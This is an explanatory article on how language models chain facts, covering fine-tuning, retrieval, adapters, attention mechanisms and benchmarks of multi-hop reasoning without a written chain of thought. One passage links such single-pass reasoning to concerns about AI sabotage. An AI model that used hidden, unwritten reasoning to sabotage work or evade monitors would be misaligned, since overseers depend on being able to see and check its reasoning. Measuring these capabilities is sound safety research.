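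The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest had trouble even when the news was in the prompt. Models with 3 billion parameters or more did well in that case, but poorly after fine-tuning on the news item itself.

Park and colleagues then put the news in each model's prompt and had the model write its own training material, in the form of paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers. To produce the questions and answers, the model wrote questions about the news, then answered each one in a new conversation that included the news. The training data included the questions and answers but not the news. Training on questions and answers worked best, while paraphrases helped little. With questions and answers, the larger models came close to their scores with the news in the prompt in mathematics and coding. A clear gap remained in the other three subjects,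 even with 1,024 generated conversations for each news item.

Putting the news back in front of each question during training removed almost all of the benefit. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. When the news is in the text, the model can already predict the answer from it, so training hardly changes the weights. Park and colleagues point out that textbooks have the same form, defining a concept and then using it. Much the same effect made sentence splitting useful in the DeepMind experiments.

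Fine-tuning could also interfere with prompting. In most runs, as a model got better at answering from its weights, at some point it got worse at answering with the news in its prompt. Longer training often reversed this decline.

### Fine-tuning against retrieval on real events

People usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds a few relevant passages and adds them to the question, rather than putting a whole collection in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RAG with fine-tuning, using Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024, which were too recent for the three tested models to have seen in training. The test has over 10,000 multi-hop questions with four options each, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

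| Model | No new information | Fine-tuned on the articles | Passages in the prompt | Fine-tuned on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Training on the articles helped only slightly, while retrieval more than doubled the scores. Stored facts scored higher still in the last column, but that comparison is not fair. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same short passages, so a training question may have revealed the answer to a test question, or a conclusion close to it.

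These models also had an extra output layer trained to pick the right option, so they may have learned what right answers look like. A second test, on general science, gives some sign of this. Fine-tuning on questions also raised accuracy there, from roughly 35–45% to around 80% or more, although the training questions did not have to cover the same facts as the test questions. Testing a model fine-tuned on questions about other events would have shown how much of the gain on the news test came from knowing the news.

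### Documents as small sets of weights

Parametric retrieval-augmented generation combines the two approaches. Each document gets an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on that document alone. When a question comes in, the system finds the relevant documents and adds their adapters to the model's weights θ, which gives

θ + Δθ<sub>1</sub> + Δθ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δθ<sub>k</sub>

Documents can be encoded in an adapter instead of placed in the prompt. Earlier studies reported that this beat ordinary retrieval on multi-hop questions, but *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the apparent advantage came from the scoring, which penalized long answers. When asked what a singer had fractured in an accident, a model with an adapter answered "her nose" and got full marks, while a model with the text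 in its prompt gave the same answer in a full sentence and got a third of the marks.

They scored answers only on whether they were right and tested the method on 300 news articles from 2025, which the models could not have learned about in pretraining. Each system got the correct passages as adapters, as text or as both. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| What the model had | Questions about one fact | Questions combining several facts |
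|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.7% | 18.0% |
| Adapters | 21.7% | 19.0% |
| Text | 74.0% | 65.7% |
| Adapters and text | 80.0% | 74.3% |

The adapters alone were almost useless for combining facts, but they did hardly better on single facts, so the main problem is that they didn't store the facts well.

The format of Tang and colleagues' training examples may explain this. Each example contained the passage, then a question, then the answer, a format that Park and colleagues found to prevent learning. It would also explain why adapters help when the text is present, since they were trained to answer with the passage in view. Tang and colleagues instead propose that an adapter stores the general subject of a passage without its details, which helps the model find those details in the text. Adapters for passages from the same article were somewhat more alike than adapters for unrelated passages,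 which supports their explanation, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

Adapters also take up a lot of space. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each passage needs about 6.7 megabytes.

### Attempts in 2026 to store documents in a usable form

Several newer methods train a model without the document to imitate the same model with the document in its prompt. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) focuses on the tokens where having the document changes the model's prediction most. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) trains a separate network to turn any passage into an adapter, which avoids training a new adapter for each passage. Training on questions teaches only the facts those questions cover, so *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) first trains the model to continue, rewrite and reconstruct the documents, and then trains it on questions.

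Storing facts more reliably doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), small models recalled single facts almost perfectly but answered two-hop questions no better than chance. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) describes a direct test of composition that merged the adapters of two entities to answer a two-hop question. The merged adapters failed, but so did the model with both sets of facts in its prompt. Those facts did not contain the answer, so the test could not show whether merging works.

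Another approach trains the model to think before it answers, without changing the stored facts. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching right answers. The habit carried over to new facts not used in that training, which is an advantage over adding inferences to the training data. The model still did much worse on reversals than when the facts were in its prompt, because it was unreliable at checking its own candidate answers.

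*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) finds that copying a model's internal state from one layer to another can make the model answer correctly where it otherwise fails. The model has stored the fact, but not in the layer where the rest of the computation needs it. To fix this, the paper trains the earlier layer to match the deeper one that holds the fact.

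*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* examines how a model represents the bridge, the entity that links two facts. Suppose an edit to the weights changes Russ's spouse from Ann to Hay. The paper tests whether the model's internal state at "Russ's spouse" is now closer to its state on reading "Hay" than to its state on reading "Ann". With AlphaEdit, an existing editing method, it was closer to "Hay" in 68% of the cases and layers examined, and the model combined the new fact with a second one 53% of the time. With the strongest setting of the paper's own method, the figures were 84% and 71%. Across 18 ways of writing facts into Qwen2.5, the correlation between this resemblance and the rate of combining facts successfully was 0.95.

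This is good evidence for Balesni and colleagues' guess that a mismatch at the bridge is the cause. But it comes from facts edited to connect with what the model had already learned, not from two new facts learned separately.

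## How a model chains two facts in the prompt, and when it fails

When both facts are in the prompt, a model doesn't have to recall anything. It has to find the sentence about Russ, take the name "Hay" from it, and use that name to find the sentence about Hay's birthplace. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, worked out how a transformer can do this by training one small enough to inspect completely. It had three layers with one attention head each. (An attention head is a unit that moves information between tokens, and large models have many in every layer.)

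Guo and colleagues trained a model on sequences of symbols. Each pair of symbols stood for a fact, and two pairs that shared a symbol formed a chain. Each sequence listed the ten pairs from five chains in mixed order, then ended with the first symbol of one chain, and the model had to give that chain's last symbol. They drew the symbols from a vocabulary of 30 and reassigned them for every sequence, so the weights could not store any of the facts.

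The trained model was almost always right, and skipping its MLP layers made practically no difference because attention alone combined the facts. In large models the MLP layers seem to hold much of the stored knowledge, so chaining facts in the prompt may depend little on the components used to recall stored facts.

### One hop per layer

With two chains instead of five, and names instead of symbols, a sequence could look like this:

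Russ Hay | Kim Dale | Hay Showing | Dale Bergen | Russ

The bars are there only for readability. The last word is the question, and the right answer is "Showing".

In this kind of transformer, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The first "Russ" therefore can't hold any information about the "Hay" that follows it, and the model has to record the link at "Hay". The three layers then work as follows:

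1. The first layer copies the first word of each pair to the second, going by position alone. "Hay" now carries a copy of "Russ", "Dale" a copy of "Kim", "Showing" a copy of "Hay", and "Bergen" a copy of "Dale".
2. The second layer compares the question, "Russ", with these copies. The match is at "Hay", so attention brings "Hay" to the end of the sequence.
3. The third layer compares "Hay" with the same copies. The match is now at "Showing", so attention brings "Showing" to the end, and the model gives it as the answer.

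Guo and colleagues call this the sequential query mechanism. In each hop, the model searches for a matching copy of a token, and the result of the first search becomes the search term for the second. This is easy in the prompt because the "Hay" that ends one fact and the "Hay" that begins the other are the same token. For stored facts, Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model's representation of a name at the end of one fact doesn't match its representation of that name at the start of another.

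### Guessing comes before chaining

Before the model learned to work this way, it answered with the last symbol of a chain chosen at random, so it was right about a fifth of the time. It had reached this stage by about step 400 of training.

Even this takes some computation, because in the example the model has to exclude "Hay" and "Dale" and choose between "Showing" and "Bergen". All four come second in a pair, but "Hay" and "Dale" also come first in another pair. At this stage of training, the second layer gives each second word a record of all the first words before it, whichever pair they belong to. The third layer adds up contributions from all the second words, weighting them equally. Each second word's contribution raises that word's own score and lowers the scores of the first words in its record.

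The score of "Hay" therefore rises with the pair "Russ Hay" and falls with "Showing" and "Bergen", which both come after "Hay" has appeared as a first word. The score of "Dale" rises once and falls with "Bergen". Nothing lowers the scores of "Showing" and "Bergen", because neither comes first. The question doesn't affect the choice between them.

Guo and colleagues found that, at step 400, the last symbol of a chain raised its own score by 7.14 and lowered the score of a bridge that had appeared before it by 1.55. It had almost no effect (−0.02) on bridges that appeared later, so the lowering depended on what was in the sequence rather than on a fixed association in the weights.

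At around step 800 the accuracy jumped, and the model soon answered almost every question correctly.

### Why the jump is sudden

To find the cause of the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the mechanism to three numbers: α for the strength of the copying, β for the search that finds the bridge and γ for the search that finds the answer. The simplified model contains no guessing. It uses the function

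S(u, M) = e<sup>u</sup> / (e<sup>u</sup> + M)

which is the share of attention that goes to an item with score u when the others, M in number, have a score of zero. If N is the sequence length and V the size of the vocabulary, the three steps and the loss are

w<sub>1</sub> = S(α, N)  (copying)

w<sub>2</sub> = S(β · w<sub>1</sub>, 2N)  (finding the bridge)

w<sub>3</sub> = S(γ · w<sub>1</sub> · w<sub>2</sub>, 2N)  (finding the answer)

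loss = −ln S(30 · w<sub>3</sub>, V)

The delay follows from the products. Suppose α, β and γ all start at zero. With N = 23, w<sub>1</sub> is then about 0.04 and w<sub>2</sub> about 0.02, so their product is about 0.0009. Increasing γ reduces the loss only in proportion to this product. Increasing α or β doesn't reduce it at all, because both affect the answer only through a term multiplied by γ, which is still zero. Training therefore makes hardly any progress until all three have grown a little. After that, growth in each one speeds up the other two. In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then dropped as the three numbers rose together.

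This is good evidence that learning to chain is enough to produce a sudden jump, and that the slow progress before it came from learning to guess. But the similarity between 800 and 1,000 steps means little, because the simulation used a different training algorithm and a much higher learning rate.

A larger model went through similar stages. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j among irrelevant ones, and the model had to give the value of w. The chains were one to four hops long. The model first learned only that the answer is a digit, which made it right 12% of the time. It then learned to pick the number on the first or second line, where long chains often begin, and this shortcut raised its accuracy to 56%. It learned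 to follow the chains only much later, and its final accuracy was above 99.9%.

The shortcut was still present in the finished model. When the answer to a multi-hop question was on the first line, an early layer sent it straight to the output. In other programs, the number traveled at least partly along the chain, from k = 2 to j = k to w = j. The question comes after all the lines and can't affect how the model processes them, so the model was combining facts before it reached the question. Guo and colleagues' model instead starts from the question and looks up one fact at a time. A right answer therefore doesn't show which method a model used.

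### How many layers a chain needs

Looking up one fact per layer takes k + 1 layers for k hops, because the copying needs its own layer. A transformer can in principle use fewer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that ⌊log<sub>2</sub> k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for a closely related task.

| Hops | One hop per layer | Sanford and colleagues' construction |
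|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 layers | 3 layers |
| 4 | 5 layers | 4 layers |
| 8 | 9 layers | 5 layers |
| 16 | 17 layers | 6 layers |

The saving comes from joining facts in parallel. After the copying step, "Showing" carries "Hay". The second layer can use this to find the "Hay" that carries "Russ", and copy "Russ" to "Showing". This links the two ends of the chain, so the last layer only has to match the question with "Russ". In a longer chain, every part can do this at once, so each further layer doubles the distance covered.

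Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers on chains of up to 16 hops, and these learned a method that takes fewer layers than following one hop per layer. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, and the attention patterns resembled those in the proof. The model of Guo and colleagues learned to follow one hop per layer instead. For two hops both methods need three layers, so the other method would not have saved any, but a six-layer model can't follow 16 hops at one hop per layer.

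A model can write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer needs to write at least k tokens to follow k hops, unless it is extremely wide. But a shortage of layers can't explain why a large model would fail at two hops in its prompt, because the task needs three layers and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32.

### Finding the bridge in a language model

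Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, looked for the first hop in real questions and passages, which are much messier than pairs of symbols. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers. One of their examples is "Where did the author of Princeps Pastorum die?" The author is Pope John XXIII, whom the question doesn't name. As the model reads the question, a few attention heads bring information from "John XXIII" in one of the passages to the words that describe him, so the model has found the bridge before it writes anything.

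Eight of the model's 1,152 heads, all in layers 18 to 22, did this best. Liu and colleagues disabled these heads by replacing their output with its average, and tested the model on 304 two-hop questions. Each question came with the two relevant passages and four distractors.

| | Question describes the bridge | Question names the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| All heads working | 40.1% | 62.5% |
| Eight selected heads disabled | 19.7% | 53.6% |

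Disabling eight random heads in the same layers lowered the score by at most 4 points. The selected heads matter most when the question doesn't name the bridge, which is what we would expect if they find the bridge. Most of their effect came from disabling them at the words of the description, such as "the author of Princeps Pastorum".

This resembles the second layer of the three-layer model, except that the bridge appears at the words that describe it instead of at the end of the question. In questions with several bridges, each one tended to appear at its own description. Liu and colleagues wanted to improve document search and did not trace how the model gets from the bridge to the answer, so their experiment doesn't show whether that step also matches the three-layer model.

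Chaining is only part of the problem. When the questions named the bridge, leaving only one fact to look up, the model still got more than a third of them wrong (right-hand column).

### Distracting chains

Guo and colleagues then tested the base version of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, which had only been pretrained. They wrote templates on family relations, geography, languages, biology and time zones, and filled them with arbitrary or invented names. In one template, A is B's father and B is C's father, and the text stops just before the name of A's grandchild. They measured the probability the model gave to the correct next word.

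Llama 2 did well with one such chain in the prompt. Adding a second chain about other people roughly halved the probability of the right answer on every topic. With more chains, the probability fell further, and the right answer was hardly more probable than the name at the end of any other chain.

So the good result with one chain was not evidence that the model chained the two facts. A model that picks a chain at random and names its end is always right when there is only one chain, but right only half the time when there are two. Any test of two-hop reasoning in the prompt therefore needs at least one distracting chain of the same form.

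Guo and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 was in the same state as their small model just before its jump, and that a little training would make it jump too. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. Afterwards it gave the right answer a high probability even with five chains in the prompt, although the fine-tuning prompts had only two. A model that had only learned a trick for choosing between two chains would probably have failed with five. But they did not look for the sequential query mechanism inside Llama 2, so the evidence that it uses this mechanism is indirect.

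With one distracting chain, the somewhat newer base models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B all did about as badly as Llama 2. With more chains, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 did better and OLMo did worse.

Distractors also seem to cause errors in longer texts. *CRiT-QA* (2026) pairs each question with as many distracting chains as the question has hops. Between two hops and four, GPT-4o's score for overlap with the right answer fell from 52.8 to 36.5, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 28.9 to 10.2. Since hops and distractors increase together, these figures don't show how much each contributed to the decline.

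### Two hops about birth years

*Physics of Language Models* reports the largest controlled test of this skill in base models. The test covers 64 pretraining runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens of web text. Some of the models were transformers and others were "linear" models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory.

The prompt gives three people's birth years, then pairs each person with a new person born in the same year. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987, and Ann is the bridge between the two facts. The names and years are random, and a short instruction explains the two kinds of statement. Each model answers 1,000 such questions without writing out intermediate steps. Choosing one of the three years at random would give 33.3% accuracy.

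In a one-hop version, the prompt states five people's birth years and asks for one of them. With no other text in the prompt, the models that trained on a trillion tokens scored between 99.1% and 100%. On the two-hop question, all of them except the 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed within 5 points of 33.3%. Those transformers reached about 50%, which is what a model would score if it followed the chain a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise:

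0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5

A model would also score 50% by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two, so even that score may not mean that the model sometimes follows the chain.

When 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements, most of this advantage disappeared. The transformers still answered at least 99.5% of one-hop questions correctly at that length, so they could still retrieve the birth years. But the one-hop test doesn't check whether a model can read a same-year statement, and some failures could come from misreading those statements.

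Giving the models three worked examples made no noticeable difference, and using other wordings or facts about cities and colleges did not help either. About half of the models had "Canon" layers, which mix each token with the three before it, so much of the copying step was built in. These models did no better, so the missing part is probably the search that follows the copying.

Scores near 33.3% match the guessing stage, in which a model has learned what kind of answer to give but not which one. Ordinary text may contain too few examples for models to learn the skill. By the time of its jump, the three-layer model had trained on about 410,000 sequences that required the skill. *Physics of Language Models* also cites earlier experiments in which transformers with under 100 million parameters learned multi-hop retrieval almost perfectly from artificial data full of examples, so small models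 have enough capacity to learn it.

### Why other models succeed

Results are very different for larger models that have had further training after pretraining. The three that Detkov and colleagues tested, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, made no errors at two hops among 16 decoy chains and were right at least 94% of the time at three hops. They got worse with more hops. Kimi fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, and the other two were no better than chance at six. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Claude Opus 4.5 also made no errors at two and three hops when the prompt contained lookup tables and repeated them.

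The number of distractors can't explain the difference between these models and the base models. The base models failed with only two irrelevant birth years in the prompt, while DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron succeeded with eight times as many distracting chains.

The form of the task explains more. The same three large models mostly failed to name a point two steps away in a random network given as a list of connections. Besides the list format, this was harder because each point had about three connections on average, which could be followed in either direction, and the answer could not be a direct neighbor of the starting point. In the chains of facts, each step had only one continuation. A mechanism that searches for a single matching copy suits such chains but not networks. This doesn't explain the failures on birth years, where each step also has only one continuation.

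That leaves size and training. *Physics of Language Models* argues that training after pretraining mostly sharpens skills a model already has, and recommends including multi-hop examples in pretraining from early on. Its evidence about late training comes from other skills, such as correcting errors in math solutions. But the Llama 2 experiment suggests that late training can teach a model to answer two-hop questions, since 1,000 prompts were enough to repair a 7-billion-parameter base model, at least on questions of that kind. A modern model's later training includes many examples of answering questions about supplied text, which could have a similar effect.

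But general training of this sort may not be enough for a small model. Llama 3 8B Instruct had received it, yet in Balesni and colleagues' experiment it answered only some of the questions correctly when the facts were in its prompt. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron are much larger and more heavily trained, so their success doesn't show whether size or training matters more. Running the birth-year test on one family of models at several sizes, before and after post-training, would separate the two effects.

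## How often models combine facts learned in pretraining

The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine those facts at all without writing out a step. Models do better with real facts from pretraining, and the newest do much better than those of a year or two ago. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026), Subramani asked two OpenAI models 24 homemade questions and told them to answer immediately, without working anything out. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every question, and often far better.

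Four of the questions use the same chain but start at different points. The longest version names only Albert Einstein. To answer it, a model needs the city where he was born, the longest river through that city, the last national capital downstream, the inventor that capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. The shorter versions instead name the city, the river or the capital.

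| The question starts from | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The river | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The city | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

These percentages come from asking each version 20 or 50 times, so they cover only one chain of facts. Some of the right answers could also be guesses. Most surnames have between three and twelve letters, which leaves about ten likely elements, and Astra's 20% on the longest version is only 4 right answers out of 20. A model might also skip the river, because few capitals have an airport named after an inventor. But if Astra had always done that, the extra steps at the start should not have lowered its accuracy as much as they did.

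Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning in any of the answers. One possible cause of the improvement is that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which reuses the same layers within a single pass (Raschka, *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*).

This test was informal. The more systematic tests are older, and most of the work in them went into making sure that correct answers came from combining facts.

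### Answers a model may already have read

Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many web pages mention her together with the United States, so a model could name the country it associates with her without recalling when she was born. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

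*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) uses this example to introduce SOCRATES, a test set meant to exclude such shortcuts. The team dropped every question whose first and last entities might have appeared together in a training text. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the team searched public collections of text. The team also removed cases where a model could guess the answer or get it from only part of the question.

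The team then measured composability, which is 1 minus the compositionality gap. The best models reached about 80% when the bridge was a country and about 5% when it was a year. They did much better when they could write out the steps.

Those figures are for models from 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were current, so they no longer show what the best models can do. The difference between countries and years still matters for interpreting other results. If the same model can score 80% or 5% depending on whether the bridge is a country or a year, its average depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the test set contains. Two careful studies could therefore correctly report very different success rates for the same model.

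The SOCRATES paper also examined the models' internal activity and found traces of the bridge more often for the kinds of question that models answered well. So when the bridge is a year, models may often fail at the first lookup.

Filtering out shortcuts also removes many of the best-known facts, because when two entities never appear together in billions of web pages, at least one of them is often obscure. The filter can't remove every shortcut, because a text can refer to an entity without using the name used in the search.

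### Questions built from numbers

In January 2026, Greenblatt built questions from chains of facts so arbitrary that hardly anyone would have written down the answers. In one example, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but writers have little reason to connect the two.

Every chain goes through a whole number. This can be an element's atomic number, the age at which a famous person died, the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives, or the answer to a trivia question such as how many plays Shakespeare wrote. The number then picks out something else:

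- the element with that atomic number
- the US state that was that many in order to join the union
- the winner of a Nobel Prize, an acting Oscar or the Miss America title in the year 1900 plus that number

A third hop can go from the state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from the prizewinner to a year or day of birth. One three-hop question starts from the atomic number of iodine, which is 53. The model then has to recall who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1953 (Frits Zernike) and the day of the month he was born. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly.

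To keep accuracy from guessing under 5%, Greenblatt used only templates with many possible answers, none of them very common. He did the same for the numbers and names in the middle of each chain, so that guessing them wouldn't help a model much. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that is presumably decent at guessing, scored very low. He also left out years in which several people shared a prize, and did not ask for the birthdays of Miss America winners, since a model may never have learned them.

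In some runs he put filler tokens after the question (the meaningless count from 1 to 300).

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Guessing might do as well on the three-hop questions.

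Greenblatt reports checking the single facts only with Claude Opus 4.5, so some of GPT-4's failures may be due to facts it didn't know. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the one-hop questions correctly. If it could recall facts just as reliably in the middle of a chain, it would get about 0.997 × 0.997, or 99.4%, of the two-hop questions right. It did get 96.8% of the whole set right when it could reason in writing. When it had to answer at once, it did worse than the older Opus 4 and so got fewer than 31% of the two-hop questions right, even though it knew nearly all the single facts.

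Models do worse on longer chains. If each join between two facts succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, Gemini would score 36% at three hops (0.60 × 0.60) and about 22% at four. Its actual score at three hops was close to this, at 34%, but at four hops it and every other model Greenblatt tested were at or near chance. Something besides separate failures adding up seems to limit the longer chains.

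The scores also depend on how familiar the facts are. On a subset limited to US states and chemical elements, which Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4 with filler scored 52%, up from 31% on the full set. Gemini scored 53%, down from 60%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award, and the subset has no award questions.

The best models of 2024 scored 5% on SOCRATES when the bridge was a year. Greenblatt's bridges are also numbers, and the model must convert many of them to years before using them. Gemini's 60% on Greenblatt's questions suggests that numerical bridges no longer make models fail almost every time. However, the two test sets have different questions, and only SOCRATES excludes those for which a model lacks one of the facts.

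The chains in Greenblatt's test are also much stranger than most combinations people need. One reader asked why the test should matter to people worried about AI sabotage, since a model would probably have seen the facts relevant to sabotage together in training. Greenblatt agreed that these facts would be much more closely associated than the ones in his questions, but he thinks the test is interesting because it may reveal a more general weakness in what current models can do within a single pass.

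### Filler, repetition and hidden reasoning

It isn't obvious why counting to 300 helps. The filler gives the model several hundred more tokens at which to compute, each of which can draw on the question. It doesn't give the model a longer series of steps before it answers, because the model reads the filler in the same forward pass as the question and every token goes through the same number of layers. Accuracy rose smoothly as Greenblatt added more filler, but his experiment doesn't show what the model does with the extra tokens.

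Repeating the question helped about as much as adding filler, and the benefit of repetition has a plausible explanation. Each token can use only what came before it, so a model processing "What element has atomic number" has not yet reached the word "Tesla". When the question is repeated, the model can process the same words with the whole question already in context.

Filler still helps some newer models on other tasks. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a count to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. It made almost no difference on several other tests, and shorter counts lowered the score on one of them.

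The Gemini results are somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the start of the model's reply himself, so that it would go straight to the answer. He sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. But Gemini might sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the reasoning.

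Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated Gemini's scores at a bit under 10%. He had limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit made little difference. Gemini also failed at four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped just as much. The unusual setup may also have lowered Gemini's scores. The Opus 4 results don't have this problem and show the same pattern with lower scores.

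### The same kind of chain with the facts in the prompt

Greenblatt then gave Opus 4.5 the facts in the prompt, with a table of every possible entry for each hop. The physics prize table listed Wilhelm Röntgen for 1901 and then Lord Rayleigh for 1904, skipping the years Greenblatt had excluded. Opus 4.5's perfect scores at two and three hops, mentioned earlier, come from this test, with the question and tables repeated. At four hops, it got more than 75% right.

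The same model answered fewer than 31% of the two-hop questions correctly from memory, although it recalled 99.7% of the single facts. That low score can't be due to an inability to parse nested questions or to carry out three dependent steps in one pass.

Looking facts up in a table is much easier than recalling them. If one table gives 53 for iodine and the next lists a winner beside 53, the model only has to find the same string twice. Greenblatt calls this a simple algorithmic task that doesn't depend on knowledge. The tables also narrow the choice to a short list of candidates in a uniform format, whereas a model working from memory has to pick out one fact among everything it learned in pretraining. The tables' convenience therefore explains part of the difference between the two scores. Detkov and colleagues removed some of that convenience by giving the facts as sentences among decoys,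 and their models still did far better with the facts in the prompt than from memory.

The newest models still seem to combine facts better when the prompt supplies them than when they must recall them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* includes 1,000 questions from a lookup test that appears to supply its facts in the prompt. GPT-5.5 got 63% of them right and Astra got all of them, including chains of ten hops. If the Einstein chain is typical, Astra often failed at four to six hops when it had to recall the facts.

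### Recalling several facts side by side

Some of Greenblatt's addition questions required models to recall more than two numbers, each of which could be looked up independently. Models did better on these than on chains with as many hops, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. Even their wrong answers could be close. With six numbers to recall and add, Gemini came within 10 of the right total 75% of the time, and half of the totals were 288 or more, so it must have recalled most of the numbers at least roughly. With three or four numbers, its totals tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes left one out.

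In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, and he posed two questions. The first asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The second asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 got this wrong every time, while Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

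Greenblatt wrote a larger set of questions of each kind. Opus 4.5 saw each question repeated five times, and Gemini had filler.

| Model | Add two recalled numbers | Add two recalled numbers, then name the element |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |

The two sets don't use exactly the same facts, because the second doesn't include atomic numbers among the numbers to be added. This probably matters little, since Gemini and Opus 4.5 did about as well on sums that included an atomic number as on the first set as a whole. Naming the element with a given atomic number is one of the easiest lookups in the test when the question states the number, but it becomes hard when the model has to work out the number first and use it without writing it down.

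## Why two lookups in a single pass are hard

Stored facts may be hard to chain because a transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so the second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first.

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. Suppose, to simplify, that each fact is stored in just one layer of a 32-layer model. The table shows one forward pass, from the bottom layer to the top, for each order in which the two facts could be stored.

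| Layer | First fact in the earlier layer | First fact in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Recalls that John Lennon performed "Imagine" | Holds the fact about Lennon's spouse, but no layer has identified Lennon yet |
| 20 | Uses "John Lennon" to recall Yoko Ono | Recalls that John Lennon performed "Imagine" |
| 32 | Outputs "Yoko Ono" | Can't output "Yoko Ono", because no layer after 20 holds the fact about Lennon's spouse |

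In the right-hand column, the model has both facts and can answer either one-hop question, but the pass never returns to layer 10. Writing out "John Lennon" solves this because the next pass starts again at the first layer.

Facts in the prompt mostly avoid the problem because attention can reach them from every layer. Once one layer has found Lennon, any later layer with a suitable attention head can find the sentence about Lennon's spouse. The two searches still have to happen in order, as in the sequential query mechanism, but the same two attention heads can do them for any names.

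### Traces of the two hops

The first detailed evidence comes from two 2024 studies of models that are now very old. Yang and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They took the model's internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into next-token probabilities, as if it had come from the top layer. If the model had found the bridge, Stevie Wonder, then "Stevie" should be more probable there than when the prompt names a different song, such as "Thriller". In the best layer, "Stevie" and its equivalents in other prompts were more probable 71% of the time for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

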